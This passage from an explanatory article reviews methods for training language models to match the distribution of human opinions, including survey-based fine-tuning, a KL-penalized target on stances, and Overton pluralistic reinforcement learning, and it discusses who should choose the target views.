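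The clear cases of over-dispersion came from programming problems. Before training, both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied than human solutions, while both Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied. Training on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level of variety. None of the four assistants clearly had too wide a range of opinions on the surveys, but base models often spread their survey answers more evenly across the options than the public does. Making a model more varied improves it only until it matches the variety of the people it is meant to represent.

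Like entropy, the ratio measures spread alone, so a developer has to check the distance from the public as well.

### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

A model that has only memorized poll results is of little use, because anyone can look those up. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tests for memorization with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and OpinionQA. Training on 70% of the questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.12 on those questions and to 0.13 on held-out questions. The best single temperature reached only 0.17, so the model learned something about which answers are popular, beyond flattening its own answer distribution.

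Training the model on one of eight topics at a time also improved its match with the public on almost every other topic. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, probably because the same attitudes affect answers to both.

The OpinionQA training did not obviously change the model's written answers. When the model was asked eight open questions 100 times each, including what it thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare, its answers showed no visible difference after training. By contrast, the one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues changed written answers a good deal, even though it used only multiple-choice questions. This may be because Dierking and colleagues had their models write out the chosen option as a sentence, whereas the OpinionQA training changed only the probabilities of the answer letters. If so, training on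 answer letters is unlikely to make a chatbot voice a wider range of opinions.

Side effects were hard to predict. After the OpinionQA training, the model scored lower on a general knowledge test in nearly all of the 15 subjects shown, perhaps because both tasks use answer letters. A second version was trained on the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. It improved on the knowledge test, but about a third of its stories broke off early, and its jokes regularly stopped before the punch line. These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may be less prone to such side effects.

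### RLHF with a target for each view

A developer may want to keep RLHF for its benefits and prevent it from removing views on selected questions. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual objective. Let p be the share of the model's answers that express each view and q the target shares. The quantity to maximize becomes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where λ is the price of departing from the target. Preference matching and MARA derive the final mix from the reward scores, but here the developer sets q separately, so the target need not follow the raters' votes.

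If each answer expresses exactly one view, the optimum has a simple relationship to ordinary RLHF. For an answer y that expresses view v,

π*(y) = π_RLHF(y) · p*(v) / p_RLHF(v)

where π_RLHF is the optimum without the new penalty and p* is the new mix of views. The fraction is the same for every answer that expresses v, so the penalty changes how often each view appears and leaves the proportions among the answers within a view alone.

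Suppose that after ordinary RLHF, two essays in favor of closing the city center have probabilities of 80% and 16%, and two essays against it have probabilities of 3% and 1%. A strict 60/40 target changes these to 50% and 10% for the essays in favor, and 30% and 10% for those against. The better essay in favor is still five times as likely as the weaker one, and the better essay against is still three times as likely. The model therefore keeps what it learned from RLHF about writing a good essay for either side.

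With a finite λ, the new mix is a compromise between the ordinary result and the target:

p*(v) ∝ p_RLHF(v)^(1−w) · q(v)^w, with w = λ / (β + λ)

In the 60/40 vote, with an even reference model and a β of 0.1, ordinary RLHF gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time. Adding a 60/40 target with a λ of 0.1 lowers that to 90%, and a λ of 1 lowers it to 68%. If the developer keeps λ at 1 and reduces the KL penalty to zero, the share rises only to 69%, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate the minority's answer. A view with a positive target share can still become rare if its answers score much lower than the others, but it can't vanish merely because β is small.

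#### From the formula to a working method

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and a second to place each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the two sides. Unlike the formula, it pools recent answers to all the relevant prompts, because measuring the mix of stances for every prompt would take too many samples. It then rewards stances that are rarer in the pool than in the target.

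A model can satisfy a pooled target without offering two views on anything. The pool would look balanced even if the model always argued for closing the city center and always argued against a new cycle lane. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, since users give a model many prompts and seldom repeat one. That is reasonable for a broad value such as individualism. But someone who asks only about the city center would get the same side every time, as would everyone else who asked about it. The theorem also doesn't cover the pooled version, so there is no guarantee that training leaves the answers within each view unchanged.

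The test consists of two training runs on a Llama 3 8B model. The first rewarded competitive achievement and set a target for attitudes to authority. The average probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% at the first saved checkpoint to 97%, while the KL divergence between the model's stances on authority and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second run rewarded indulgence over restraint and set a target for individualism. Its divergence from the target fell from 1.12 to 0.67, a proportionally smaller drop, partly because many questions involved both values and the reward worked against the target.

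These results show only that a reward and a target can operate together. The trained model was compared with the model before training, not with an ordinary RLHF run that used the same reward, so the penalty's own contribution is uncertain. The method is also limited by the accuracy of its stance judge. Both targets gave zero weight to the balanced stance in the middle of the scale, and part of the second run's progress came from reducing neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Moving toward that kind of distributional target can therefore reduce Overton pluralism, because fewer answers weigh both sides.

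### Rewarding one answer for covering several views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model directly for Overton pluralism in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. The model first learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the training makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

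The reward has three parts. Coverage gives up to 1.5 points, based on the share of perspectives on a reference list that the answer includes. Distinctness gives up to 0.3, based on the share of the answer's perspectives that differ from one another. Correct formatting gives up to 0.2. A similarity model matches each perspective in the answer with at most one on the reference list. If the list has four perspectives and the answer includes two of them, stating one twice in different words, coverage is 1/2 and distinctness is 2/3.

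Without the small reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer as training went on, because the model could raise its coverage by adding more text. Including the reward stabilized answer length without reducing coverage. Giving distinctness the same weight as coverage, however, lowered coverage considerably.

Neither reward term, however, penalizes absurd views, a weakness that Wu and Bodhwani's validity ratio addresses. Absurd additions leave coverage unchanged and still receive the full distinctness score if they all differ. But the KL penalty and the initial training on sensible examples probably discourage them.

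Fu and colleagues used a classifier to measure how likely an answer was to express each reference perspective. Qwen3 8B averaged 21% with an ordinary prompt and 27% when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 47% without such a request. The much larger GPT-5.4 reached 39% when asked for several perspectives.

The advantage was smaller on an outside test, a version of OvertonBench with an AI judge in place of human raters. The trained Qwen3 8B scored 0.428 and the prompted one 0.337, an improvement of 27%, compared with 73% on the researchers' own data. Some of what the model learned was therefore probably specific to the style of the reference lists. GPT-5.4 with a suitable prompt scored slightly higher, at 0.441. The result is still useful because most users never ask for several perspectives, and the small trained model covers nearly as many views by default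 as a much larger one does on request.

### Choosing a method

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by score. They also differ in how new the test material was. A method that works on unfamiliar data sources has passed a harder test than one that works on additional people answering the same survey.

| Method | Material for training | What was new in the test | Kind of answer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
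| Spectrum Tuning | 38,800 texts, each with many answers | Data sources | Options, short texts and chat replies |
| Training on individual survey answers | About 3,000 answers | Respondents | Options |
| Training on poll results | Results for about 1,050 questions | Questions and topics | Options |
| Stance-distribution matching | A target mix, a reward model and two AI judges | Questions about the same values | Written answers |
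| Overton reinforcement learning | 16,000 examples, then 12,000 prompts with lists of views | An outside benchmark | Written answers with several views |

How much data a developer needs depends on the purpose. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes between improving an estimate from a few collected answers to a question and predicting answers to a question with no data. The 3,000 answers in the study by Skobelev and colleagues are enough to get the spread of answers right on surveys the model has trained on, but unfamiliar sources require more data. With a tenth of its usual data, Spectrum Tuning matched target distributions about as well as the base models did (0.086 compared with 0.083), and it did better than them only with the full set.

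Training on human answers is the obvious choice for simulating a survey, since the output is a distribution and nobody has to converse with the model. Overton reinforcement learning suits a public chatbot better, because with training on human answers each user would still read only one side. Fu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4, used as a judge, rated the trained Qwen3 8B higher than the prompted version on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity (4.73 against 4.37), so the wider coverage didn't lower the answers' ratings.

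Stance-distribution matching would be the easiest to add to an existing RLHF process, but it has the least evidence. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that chatting well and reproducing distributions faithfully conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each. All the retrained models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so we don't know whether the conflict persists in the largest assistants.

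### Whose views, and on which questions

Each of these methods requires a target distribution of views to be chosen beforehand. In stance-distribution matching, this target is the input q, and the formula applies equally to a 60/40 split, a 50/50 split or one that leaves a view out. Dierking and colleagues used two invented distributions in their tests and leave the choice of real targets to later work.

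Someone still has to choose the population and the period when using survey data. The General Social Survey data that Skobelev and colleagues used run from 1972 to 2024, and a target that pooled all those years would mix opinions given up to half a century apart. With Spectrum Tuning, the population can be named in the description, so whoever writes the description chooses it. Better reward models would represent raters' disagreements more faithfully, but that wouldn't make the raters the right people to ask.

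A list of views involves the same decision. Fu and colleagues take their reference lists from a dataset in which a language model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may favor the values of majority groups. A view that the language model didn't produce is unlikely to be on the list, and if it is missing, an answer earns no coverage credit for including it. Training toward such a list can therefore widen a model's answers only to the range of views that another model produced.

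Someone also has to decide which questions should have a target. If a quarter of the public believes that swallowed watermelon seeds are dangerous, a model that matches the public will give a quarter of its users false medical information. Few people would want that, but the decision is harder for questions that mix fact and value, such as whether closing a city center harms its shops. In stance-distribution matching, an AI judge rates from 0 to 3 how strongly a prompt involves the chosen value, and the target applies if the rating is 2 or more. The judge can sort prompts once a developer has chosen the value, but its rating doesn't measure whether disagreement about that value is worth preserving.
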